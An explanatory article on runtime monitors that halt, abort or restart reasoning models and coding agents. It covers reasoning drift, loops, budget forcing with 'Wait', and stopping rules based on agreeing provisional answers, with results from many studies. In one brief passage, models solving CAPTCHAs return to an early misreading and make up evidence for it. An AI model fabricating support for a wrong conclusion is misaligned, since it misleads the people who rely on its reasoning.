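# Runtime monitors that halt or restart a model's reasoning

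## What it means to halt or restart a line of reasoning

A *runtime monitor* is a rule or program that reads a language model's work in progress and can interrupt it. Engineers attach monitors to *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, and to *agents*, which also take actions such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web. When triggered, a monitor may cut the working short and make the model answer, discard the attempt, or start a new one. Monitors are usually meant to save computation, though some are meant instead to raise the share of tasks solved or to stop a run before it does harm. Because a monitor has to act before anyone can know how the attempt would have ended, it will sometimes stop work that was going well.

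A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on everything before it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 spend many of these tokens on intermediate steps. They explore a solution, check it, and may abandon it for another, then emit a marker that ends the reasoning and write the answer. The reasoning can be very long. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) allowed their models up to 32,768 reasoning tokens per question in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, which surveys and tests methods for cutting reasoning short.

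An agent's record contains more than reasoning. In each turn, the model usually writes some reasoning and a command. The computer executes the command and returns an *observation*, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test, which the model reads before writing the next turn. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations from one attempt is a *trajectory*. The part that exists so far is the *prefix*, which is the only information a monitor has.

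Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, describe a typical decision. A coding agent has a budget of 75,000 tokens to fix a reported fault in a software project. After 20,000 tokens, a monitor estimates that the attempt has a low chance of success. Aborting leaves 55,000 tokens for a replacement but discards everything the agent has learned about the project. In the largest collection of runs they studied, 87.51% of the attempts still going at that point had already run a test but only 32.80% had edited any code, so the monitor would mostly be judging agents that are still exploring the project.

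The computation a run needs can grow faster than its length, because an agent may have to process its entire history again at each step. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "token snowball". If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,275,000 tokens in total over fifty steps and 5,050,000 over a hundred. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it. Failed runs also tend to be longer, with much repeated searching, so they use a good part of the total computation.

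### Drift

A trajectory *drifts* when it departs from a path that leads to a correct or permitted result. Drift takes several forms, and a signal that detects one may be useless for detecting another.

The simplest kind of failure is an early error that the model carries forward. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning traces from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from American school mathematics competitions. They split each trace at its blank lines and had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, mark every segment as valid or invalid, with people checking the marks. Over 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid fell within the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the failed traces, only one segment was invalid. The later segments followed reasonably from its bad premise, so such a failure is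 hard to spot from the later text alone. *TuringSpace* (2026) found much the same in models solving interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The models misread the screen in the first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning built on that misreading. Even when their reasoning reached the right solution, they tended to return to the misreading and make up evidence for it.

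Looping is easier to recognise. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenThinker3-1.5B tried to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The model correctly reduced the problem to divisibility by 2 and by 11, but made a mistake with divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, and started again, repeating the same mistake several times. When it always chose the most likely next token, it looped in 30% of its responses to competition problems, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model. Choosing tokens more randomly removed most of the loops, but the responses were still longer than necessary.

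How often models loop depends heavily on the task. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems likely to provoke loops, such as long division to many places and the Tower of Hanoi. Loop rates on these problems ranged from 4.71% for Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode to 62% for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the closed models did not loop at all on ordinary competition problems. Duan and colleagues also found that the meaning begins to repeat before the wording does. A monitor that searches for repeated strings will therefore catch this kind of loop late.

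A model can also reason its way out of a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues print a trace in which a 7-billion-parameter model computes the wavelength of the light a hydrogen atom emits when its electron drops from level 100 to level 99. The model correctly gets 4.49 cm, but then rejects this as impossibly long for an atom, rechecks the units, tries other formulas that give the same result, and never delivers a valid answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this "harmful overthinking". To measure it, Nguyen and colleagues took correct answers obtained by stopping a trace at some point and looked at the answers obtained by stopping the same trace later. The share of later answers that were wrong ranged from 0.83%, for one model on competition mathematics, to 20.59%, for another on a test of factual accuracy. Some of that is chance variation in how a model phrases its answer, but designers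 of a monitor cannot assume that more reasoning is safer. Often the extra reasoning is only wasted. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) shows a model that had the right answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452.

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift* as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information. Each search looks reasonable by itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in a simulated stock market with instructions to maximise a fund's profits. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure, but when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. A restarted attempt that is given the old record may therefore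 inherit the drift.

For a monitor, what a model does after an error matters as much as the error itself. In the traces of Zhu and colleagues, wrong trajectories kept growing in locally plausible steps long after the error, while correct ones stayed short. They call this an "epistemic spiral". Hard problems produce both long traces and errors, so a comparison across problems proves little about any single attempt. But some of the relation between length and error remains even among attempts at the same problem. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* cites a 2025 result on problems from one competition that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly. The longer response was more likely to be wrong in 72% of them. Length is still a late signal, because by the time a trace is conspicuously long, the model has already generated most of its tokens.

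In *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined thousands of reasoning paths and concluded that models get locked into flawed patterns. Some of these patterns appeared in every model they examined, but others appeared in only one, so a monitor fitted to one model may not work unchanged on another. To correct a flawed pattern, they nudged the model's internal activations away from it without halting its reasoning.

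A model whose reasoning is "locked in" to a failure may still be able to solve the problem from an earlier point. Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid segment before each failure and let the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer, so going back could have helped. In the rest, stopping could be expected only to save tokens.

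### The parts of a monitor

Nguyen and colleagues break every early-stopping method into four parts, and the scheme stretches without strain to monitors that abort or restart.

1. When to check. Checking at every token is usually too expensive, so monitors check at paragraph breaks, at fixed token counts, or after each action of an agent.
2. What signal to read. This may be the model's own token probabilities, a provisional answer that the monitor asks for, the model's internal activations, or a score from a separate model. In budget forcing it is only the number of tokens used.
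3. What rule turns the signal into a decision. Often this is a threshold, sometimes with the condition that the signal stays past it for several checks in a row.
4. What intervention follows.

GUARD, a system that Zhu and colleagues built on their findings, measures the model's uncertainty about the next token at the start of each new paragraph. It uses *entropy*, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible tokens. If the entropy is above the 90th percentile of earlier values in the same trace, GUARD generates three short continuations, one plain, one opening with "Wait," and one opening with "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. In the last fifth of the token budget, GUARD instead ends the reasoning and makes the model answer if it is about to write "Wait".

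On a 7-billion-parameter model, GUARD raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the late cut-off, accuracy was 53.0%. This seems to strongly support halting late hesitation, but part of the gain may come from collecting answers before traces reach the experiments' hard limit of 10,000 tokens. A trace that hits the limit may never state an answer.

The interventions differ mainly in how much of the attempt they keep.

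| Intervention | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | The reasoning ends and the model answers from what it has | The prefix and an answer |
| Abort | The attempt ends without an answer | Only the unspent budget |
| Rollback | The run returns to an earlier point and continues from there | The prefix up to that point |
| Restart | A fresh attempt at the same task replaces the aborted one | Nothing, or material saved from the first attempt |
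| Warning | The monitor adds a message and the run goes on | Everything |
| Handover | The run pauses until a person decides | Everything |

Restarting an agent requires more than deleting text, because its actions have changed files and perhaps other things outside the transcript. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) therefore define a clean restart as one that also restores the task's original state. They treat clearing the conversation while keeping the agent's edits as a separate action with its own chance of success. Neither action can undo an email the agent has already sent.

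### Two kinds of false positive

A false positive is a false alarm, but an alarm does not mean the same thing in an early exit as in an abort.

An early-exit monitor stops the reasoning when it predicts that the model can answer correctly from the reasoning so far. Its typical error, which Nguyen and colleagues call "stopping before answer readiness", is to stop too soon, so the model gives a wrong answer when its full reasoning would have produced a right one. An abort monitor stops a run that it predicts will fail. Its typical error is to stop a run that would have succeeded, which leaves no answer.

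When a trace has just reached the correct solution, an early exit is ideally timed, but an abort is the worst mistake the monitor can make. On a hopeless trace, an abort saves money, while an early exit only delivers a wrong answer sooner. Error rates for the two kinds of monitor are therefore not comparable, even when both are called false-positive rates. Users are also more likely to notice a mistaken abort, which leaves them without an answer, than a premature exit, which gives them an answer that may look as good as any other.

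Neither mistake is visible at the time, since nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended. Researchers get around this by recording complete runs and then running the monitor on the recordings, as Nguyen and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues do. An operator with a live system could let a random sample of the flagged runs finish, though this uses compute that stopping them would have saved.

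### Counting the mistakes in 100 runs

Three numbers measure how well a monitor aborts runs. The table below uses results from Wang and colleagues, rounded to whole runs. Their coding agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, solved about two thirds of its test issues without the monitor, and they set the monitor to stop about 10% of the successful runs.

| | Monitor stops the run | Monitor lets it continue | Total |
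|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Would have succeeded | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

*Recall* (τ) is the share of failing runs that the monitor catches (15 of 33, or 45%). The *false-positive rate* (φ) is the share of would-be successes that it stops (7 of 67, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct (15 of 22, or 68%). If the operator aborts the flagged runs and does nothing more, the agent solves 60 tasks instead of 67 and, according to Wang and colleagues, uses 28% fewer tokens. Restarting the 22 stopped runs would make up for the lost successes only if at least 7 of the new attempts succeeded.

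Precision depends on how good the agent is as well as on the monitor. If *p* is the share of runs that would succeed, then

precision = τ(1 − *p*) / (τ(1 − *p*) + φ*p*).

A false-positive rate that is tolerable for a mediocre agent can be too high for a strong one. If the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, runs on an agent that solves 90 tasks out of 100, it catches four or five of the ten failing runs but halts nine that would have succeeded, so about two in three alarms are wrong.

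## Budget forcing: stopping or extending reasoning by counting tokens

The simplest runtime monitor only counts the tokens a model has generated. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one called *budget forcing*. A few months earlier, OpenAI had shown that its o1 model answered more accurately when it reasoned for longer, but had not published its method. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to get the same effect.

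Budget forcing can shorten or extend a model's reasoning. To impose a maximum, the controller appends the marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", once the reasoning reaches a token limit. The model then exits early and gives the best answer it can from its reasoning so far. To impose a minimum, the controller blocks the marker when the model is about to produce it and appends "Wait" instead. The model continues from that word as if it were reconsidering.

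In their example of forced continuation, the model counts the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter, skips one of the two r's near the end, and counts two. When it tries to stop, the controller blocks the marker and adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, spells the word out again and answers three. The controller does not check the answer, so it would have added "Wait" after a correct count too.

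### The s1 experiment

Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematical, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A Google reasoning model wrote a worked solution to each, and training on these solutions took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Only 53.6% of the solutions were correct, but the team kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

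On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, budget forcing raised the model's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gain leveled off after about six forced extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. These scores are now of historical interest, and they were always weak evidence because the improvement amounts to two problems out of 30. The evidence for choosing "Wait" is even weaker. With two extensions, the model solved one more AIME problem using "Wait" than using "Hmm" or "Alternatively", and with those two words it solved no more than it did without forcing. Blocking the marker without adding any word lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 93.0% to 90.2%.

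The paper's three measures for comparing ways to control reasoning have lasted better. Let *A* be a set of test runs with different amounts of reasoning, *a* the number of reasoning tokens in a run, and *f*(*a*) the accuracy at that length. With a permitted minimum *L* and maximum *U*,

control = (1/|*A*|) × Σ 1[*L* ≤ *a* ≤ *U*]

scaling = the average of (*f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*)) / (*b* − *a*) over all pairs in *A* with *b* > *a*

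performance = the largest *f*(*a*) in *A*

The bracket in the first formula equals 1 when a run stays within the limits and 0 otherwise, so control is the share of runs that comply. Scaling is the average slope of accuracy against length. Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing on AIME with three kinds of prompt instruction and with *rejection sampling*, which generates complete responses until one is short enough.

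| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

The token limit in the prompt failed because the model could not reliably count its own tokens. The step limit failed because the model wrote longer steps when the prompt allowed fewer, so it used about as many tokens as before. It did this without any training against the limit.

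A scaling score can be positive even when additional reasoning eventually lowers accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 30%, 40%, 44% and 40% at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The last doubling lowers accuracy by four points, but the average slope is still about +2.8 points per thousand tokens.

### Forcing the model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the "Wait" intervention many more times on three small reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy first rose and then fell. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal 385 tokens of reasoning, 87.3% when forced to use an average of 1,100, and 70.3% at 15,980.

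Ghosal and colleagues got better results by splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens across several independent attempts and taking the most common answer. Compared with normal reasoning, this raised the small model's accuracy by 10.1 points, while forcing a single trace to about 16,000 tokens lowered it by 11.8 points.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, got a worse result from budget forcing. They tested it on three sizes of model as an alternative to their own method, which trains a model to reason in short chunks. Whenever a model finished before using its 32,000 tokens, they cut the response at the first sign of a final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to 20 times. On AIME 2024, the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens on average while its accuracy fell steadily.

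| Model size | AIME 2024, normal → forced | AIME 2025, normal → forced |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% → 24.6% | 23.6% → 19.9% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% → 50.1% | 40.5% → 35.1% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% → 70.2% | 52.8% → 52.6% |

These figures average 128 responses per problem, so they are much steadier than the single runs in *s1*. The largest model also gained slightly on science questions and programming. But forcing does not always become harmless with size, since in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) it made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter model and could lower the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter one.

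A few extensions can help. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, allowed at most three extensions within a limit of 9,216 tokens. Using "Wait" raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.43% to 84.90% on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K arithmetic set, but brought little or no gain on the harder AIME problems. When they replaced "Wait" with a special token whose internal representation they had trained for the purpose, the same model reached 93.78% on GSM8K-Platinum.

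Their results also depended on how answers were scored. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, "Wait" lowered accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 66.03% to 62.94% when a program accepted only answers in the requested format. When a second model also judged the answers that the program could not read, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.08% to 80.14%. The forced reasoning had improved the answers but made the model less likely to format them properly. Differences in scoring may therefore partly explain why studies disagree about budget forcing.

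Budget forcing has a poorer record outside mathematics. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), forced continuation lowered 55 of 64 quality scores across eight models. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports modest gains in mathematics for a 4-billion-parameter model but a decline on a set of hard science questions. After the first few extensions, the model rarely changed its answer and mostly repeated itself.

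### How extra reasoning overwrites a right answer

Aghajohari and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024. The problem gives a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 and asks for the length of a segment AP as a fraction *m*/*n*, then for *m* + *n*. The model finds 100/13 and answers 113, which is correct, after 9,287 tokens. Forced to continue with "Wait", it checks its arithmetic and confirms 113, and does so again after a second "Wait". After the third, it looks for "a better way", starts on another method, and gets conflicting values for a different segment, AD. It settles on 13/2 without resolving the conflict and answers 15.

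The correct derivation was still in the text when the model wrote 15, but nothing in the procedure protects a result the model has already reached. The answer depends on the whole trace, so a new derivation near the end can displace a correct one from thousands of tokens earlier. Aghajohari and colleagues add that these models already check their own work, so prompting them again to reconsider mostly leads them to reopen settled questions.

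The timing of the intervention makes this more likely. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability that a model gives the right answer as its reasoning proceeds, and finds that it tends to jump at one point. When a model writes "wait" before the jump, it is more often trying to revise its reasoning. After the jump, it is usually rechecking a decision it has already made. Budget forcing inserts its "Wait" only when the model is about to stop, which will usually be after the decision.

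The word "Wait" itself may have less effect than it seems to. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), inserting "Wait," after a correct step was no more likely to make a model restate the quantity with a different value than inserting the neutral "Next,", though model judges labelled the continuations after "Wait," as attempts at revision. The experiment inserted a single word after a reasoning step, so it is weak evidence about the effect of twenty insertions at the end of a trace. It does suggest that the harm comes more from the length of the extra reasoning, where each new derivation could introduce an error, than from the word.

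Ghosal and colleagues offer a mathematical account. They picture a model's answers as spread around a typical answer with variance σ², at distance *d* from the correct one, and the reward as a bell curve of variance *w*² around the correct answer. The expected reward is then

1/√(2π(*w*² + σ²)) × exp(−*d*² / (2(*w*² + σ²))).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward is highest when *w*² + σ² = *d*². If the typical answer is far off, some extra spread helps because more answers land near the correct one. If the typical answer is already close (*d* no greater than *w*), any extra spread lowers the reward. Forced reasoning did increase the spread on GSM-8K, where the entropy of the small model's answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

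From this they conclude that the early gains are an "illusion" produced by randomness. This account explains the later decline better than the early gains. Near misses get no credit on arithmetic problems, and randomly changing wrong answers would seldom produce the right number, so a gain of five points probably includes some real correction. Simple counting is enough to explain the decline. If a model has 90 of 100 problems right and forced continuation makes two of those wrong, it must correct two of the remaining ten to keep the same score.

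### Budgets and effort levels in 2026

Commercial developers have been replacing exact budgets for reasoning tokens with coarser settings. Google's Gemini 2.5 models let developers set a number of thinking tokens, though Google said the model might overshoot or undershoot it. With Gemini 3, Google introduced a "thinking level" instead, which Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) announced in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. Anthropic deprecated its equivalent budget on Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer sets one, according to Anthropic.

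Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max" and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Fable 5.2 defaults to "high", and Anthropic warns that "max" often brings only a small gain. OpenAI's similar scale runs from "none" to "max" but varies by model. With both scales, the developer can raise or lower the amount of reasoning, but the model still determines how long it reasons on a given problem.

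Both companies also let developers set a hard limit on total output, which aborts the response if the model reaches it while still reasoning. OpenAI warns that the developer then pays for the tokens and may receive no visible answer. With budget forcing in *s1*, the controller instead ends the reasoning and collects an answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its reasoning models.

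Anthropic's *Task budgets*, in a version from June 2026, describes a third arrangement, which Anthropic has tested for agents. The model sees a running countdown of its token budget for the whole task, which gives it the count that the *s1* model could not keep for itself. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. Because the model can see the budget from the start, it may decline the task, reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours.

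### What a token count can decide

A hard limit caps the number of tokens a model can use, which a monitor that waits for a signal in the reasoning cannot do by itself. It needs no training data, and nothing written in the trace can delay it. It also produces answers from traces that would otherwise never end. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a limit of about 30,000 tokens slightly improved their model's scores on MATH500 and on science questions, because a model stuck in a loop then had to give its best guess. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), making a 4-billion-parameter model answer at the limit gave 9.44% accuracy at the smallest budget, compared with 0.56% for ordinary generation with the same total number of tokens. At a much larger budget, the scores were 69.44% and 65.00%.

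A token count does not measure how close a trace is to a solution. If an operator aborts runs at a limit of *L* tokens, the false-positive rate is the share of would-be successes that need more than *L* tokens, and the recall is the share of failing runs that exceed *L*. Lowering *L* raises both. The rule can still beat chance because failing runs tend to be longer, in coding agents as well as in mathematics.

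However, a trace's length mainly reflects how well the reasoning went, so cutting off a long trace at, say, 4,000 tokens does not fix what made it long. With rejection sampling, the *s1* model was more accurate when Muennighoff and colleagues accepted only short responses. They suggest that in most short responses the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

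Any monitor that stops runs will save tokens, but so will a lower token limit. A fair test therefore compares the two at the same average compute, including the monitor's own checks. If a monitor saves 30% of the tokens and loses one point of accuracy, it is worth using only if a plain limit that saves 30% loses more. A fair test also counts the correct answers each rule discards, since an average can hide them. Even the late cut-off behind most of GUARD's gain in accuracy depends largely on the token count.

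## Stopping when provisional answers agree

A monitor can interrupt the model and make it give a provisional answer, which provides more information than a token count. A single provisional answer may be a guess, so many of these monitors wait until several in a row agree before stopping the reasoning.

The idea comes from *self-consistency*, a method introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which doesn't interrupt the model's reasoning. The user prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several complete solutions to the same problem with enough randomness that they take different routes, and keeps the most common answer. If each of five independent attempts has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, the majority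 will be right only about 16% of the time.

Self-consistency uses a lot of compute because every solution runs to its end. An agreement rule for a single trace instead compares the answers that one attempt gives at different times. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. No monitor could eliminate all of those tokens, because a model may leave its eventual answer and come back to it, and nobody knows at the time which answer will be the last.

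### Answer Convergence and Dynasor

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, observed that models working on mathematics typically settle on their final answer after about 60% of the reasoning steps. They also proposed a stopping rule.

1. Split the reasoning into sentences as the model writes it.
2. After each sentence, make the model answer from what it has so far.
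3. If the last ten answers are identical, stop and return that answer.
4. Otherwise, discard the provisional answer and let the reasoning continue.

On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, the rule cut token use by more than 40% and slightly raised accuracy. On MATH-500 and AIME, it lowered accuracy a lot. A model can easily write ten sentences while still setting up a competition problem, and Liu and Wang acknowledge that a converged answer need not be correct. When Min and colleagues reran the method on three models, it removed 82% to 91% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks by 23 to 59 points.

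*Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Dynasor, a system for running language models for many users at once. Dynasor uses a score called Certaindex to decide which requests still need computation. For a single trace, the procedure has five steps.

1. At a fixed interval, such as every 64 tokens, append the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and a prompt for the final answer.
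2. Record the answer, then remove it and the prompt from the trace, so that they do not affect the later reasoning.
3. Disregard any answer that comes with a word of hesitation, such as "wait" or "hmm".
4. Compute the share of the last *w* answers that match the newest one.
5. Stop when this share reaches a threshold.

If *y*ₖ is the answer at check *k*, the share is

*C*ₖ = (1/*w*) × Σ 1[*y*ⱼ = *y*ₖ], summed over the last *w* checks.

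With *w* = 5 and the answers 8, 12, 12, 12, 12, the score is 0.8. Certaindex also has a version for self-consistency and other methods that follow several lines of reasoning at once. It groups *n* solutions by answer and computes the entropy *H* of the group sizes. The score is (log *n* − *H*) / log *n*. Five identical answers give 1, four identical answers out of five give 0.69, and five different answers give 0.

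Fu and colleagues tested the single-trace rule on three competition-mathematics sets with distilled DeepSeek models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It saved 11% to 29% of the tokens at the same accuracy. With the full DeepSeek-R1, it saved 12% on AIME problems and 24% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. Savings varied between problems, and on MATH500 the rule saved 53% on the 10% of problems where it cut the most. The paper's headline figure of up to 50% comes from methods that run several lines of reasoning rather than one.

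They also offer a proof that stopping on agreement is safe. It assumes that once the distribution of provisional answers has stayed the same for long enough, it will never change again. A stable run of answers then shows that the model would have given nearly the same distribution of answers at the end. This takes on the order of (*M* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*² checks, where *M* is the number of possible answers, *ε* the permitted error and *δ* the permitted chance of exceeding it. With two possible answers, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, that is about 500 checks before constant factors, far more than the handful a practical rule uses. The proof also assumes the point in dispute, and even if the assumption holds, the stable answer may be wrong.

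### What the checks cost

Suppose a model would write 3,000 tokens of reasoning if not interrupted. A monitor prompts it for an answer every 250 tokens, each check takes 20 tokens, and the monitor stops the reasoning after three identical answers in a row.

| Reasoning tokens so far | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 12 | 18 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

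The monitor stops the reasoning at 1,500 tokens. If *B* is the full length, *s* the stopping point and *p* the number of tokens used for checks, the net saving is (*B* − *s* − *p*) / *B*. Here the six checks use 120 tokens, so the saving is 46% instead of 50%.

More frequent checks can cancel the savings from stopping early. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested agreement rules with checks as often as every 64 tokens and allowed up to 32 tokens for each answer. At that frequency, if every answer used all 32 tokens, a rule would have to stop a trace before two thirds of its length to save any tokens, and a trace that it never stopped would use 50% more tokens than it would without a monitor.

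These figures count only the tokens the model writes. Mo and colleagues calculate that, without a cache, their regular checks would also require the model to reread 11 to 53 times as many tokens as it writes in a full run. Customers who can use a model only through a company's interface may have to pay for that rereading.

### Answers that are stable and wrong

Mo and colleagues recorded the provisional answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH500. In one problem, the sine of an angle is 7/25 and the task is to find the cosine of a related angle. The model answered 0 at the first check, after 64 tokens, and at each of the next 26 checks. When allowed to finish, it ended after 3,683 tokens with the correct answer, −24/25.

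The rule from the worked example would have stopped this trace at the third check, after 192 tokens, and returned 0. That would have saved more than 90% of the tokens, which is an excellent result only if accuracy is ignored. Requiring ten or twenty identical answers would not have helped. On another problem, which asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, the model answered "D" from token 384 to token 1,600, although the question had no answer options. It gave 1/8 only at the last check.

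A model must answer when a monitor demands it, even if it has not worked out an answer. Mo and colleagues demanded answers in two different wordings at the same points in the same traces. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. They also examined 134 cases in which an agreement rule had stopped on a wrong answer. The model had really settled on that answer in only about a quarter of these cases. In 57% it had not yet settled on any answer, and the rest resulted from the format of the demand.

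Across 1,500 traces, the answer was right 50.5% of the time at the first run of three matching answers without hesitation words, compared with 90.7% when the same traces ran to the end. In a second experiment by Mo and colleagues, with two models and three benchmarks, requiring longer agreement reduced the errors but eliminated the savings from stopping early.

| Identical answers required | Stops on an answer the model later left | Net tokens saved |
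|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 3 | 34% | 76% |
| 5 | 21% | 60% |
| 12 | 11% | 32% |
| 24 | 7% | 13% |
| 30 | 7% | 8% |

When the monitor required twelve matching answers, it stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these cases, the monitor returned a wrong answer where the full trace would have reached the right one. In 16, the monitor's answer was right and the full trace's would have been wrong. In the other 45, both were wrong. Some imbalance is inevitable because most of these traces end correctly, but these stops still produced 139 fewer correct answers than the full traces would have.

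Agreement within one trace is much weaker evidence of correctness than agreement in self-consistency. Each provisional answer is based on the same text as the previous one, plus a little more, so an early mistake can affect all of them. Ten matching answers show that the model's answer has stayed the same, which is evidence of correctness only on problems where a model that has stopped changing its answer is usually right. Even at the end of a trace, agreement added little in this experiment. When the last five answers matched, the final answer was right 90.4% of the time, about the same as for all traces.

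Mo and colleagues then tested 3,520 agreement rules against requirements they had set in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point of accuracy for a saving of at least 10%, and the loosest allowed 3.5 points for 30%. No rule met any of them. However, the average gave sets of six or eight competition problems the same weight as a set of 100. With every problem weighted equally, the best rule that stayed within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

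On the problems used for fitting, 478 of the rules did meet the strictest limit, so a study with a single set of problems could have reported a success. This may explain part of the gap between these results and the savings in the Dynasor paper, where Fu and colleagues also varied the settings to find the best trade-off and did not count the tokens spent on checks. Results depend heavily on the settings. Dynasor's released default lost 56 to 70 points when Mo and colleagues ran it. In tests by Min and colleagues, Dynasor lost 12 points with the same 7-billion-parameter model and only 2 with a larger one, where it saved just 3% of the tokens.

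### PUMA: checking for redundant reasoning first

PUMA, Min and colleagues' system, keeps the agreement test but applies it only when the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. A small separate model turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers that represents its content. Min and colleagues trained this model to produce similar lists for two steps when the second only restates or rechecks the first, and less similar lists when the second makes progress, even on the same topic.

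1. Compare each new step with the one before it, and flag the new step if their similarity exceeds 0.35.
2. At the first flagged step, ask for a provisional answer and compute the model's confidence in it.
3. Continue to the next flagged step and ask again.
4. Stop if the first confidence exceeds 0.98, the two answers match, and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03. Otherwise, continue.
5. After 50 steps, if several redundant steps occur in a row, stop anyway, provided that some earlier answer had a confidence above 0.8.

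Across five models and five benchmarks in mathematics and science, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens on average, counting those spent on its checks, with no average loss of accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. That gain came entirely from two AIME sets of 30 problems each, while accuracy on the other three benchmarks was level or slightly lower. The DeepSeek result is therefore better evidence that PUMA does little harm to accuracy than that it improves it.

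Min and colleagues also removed the monitor's parts one at a time. When the monitor checked for agreement at every step instead of only at redundant ones, the saving rose from 35.6% to 46.0%, but accuracy fell by 4.1 points and the model produced more than three times as many provisional answers. Dropping the requirement that the answers match lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and dropping the confidence requirement lowered it by 6.5.

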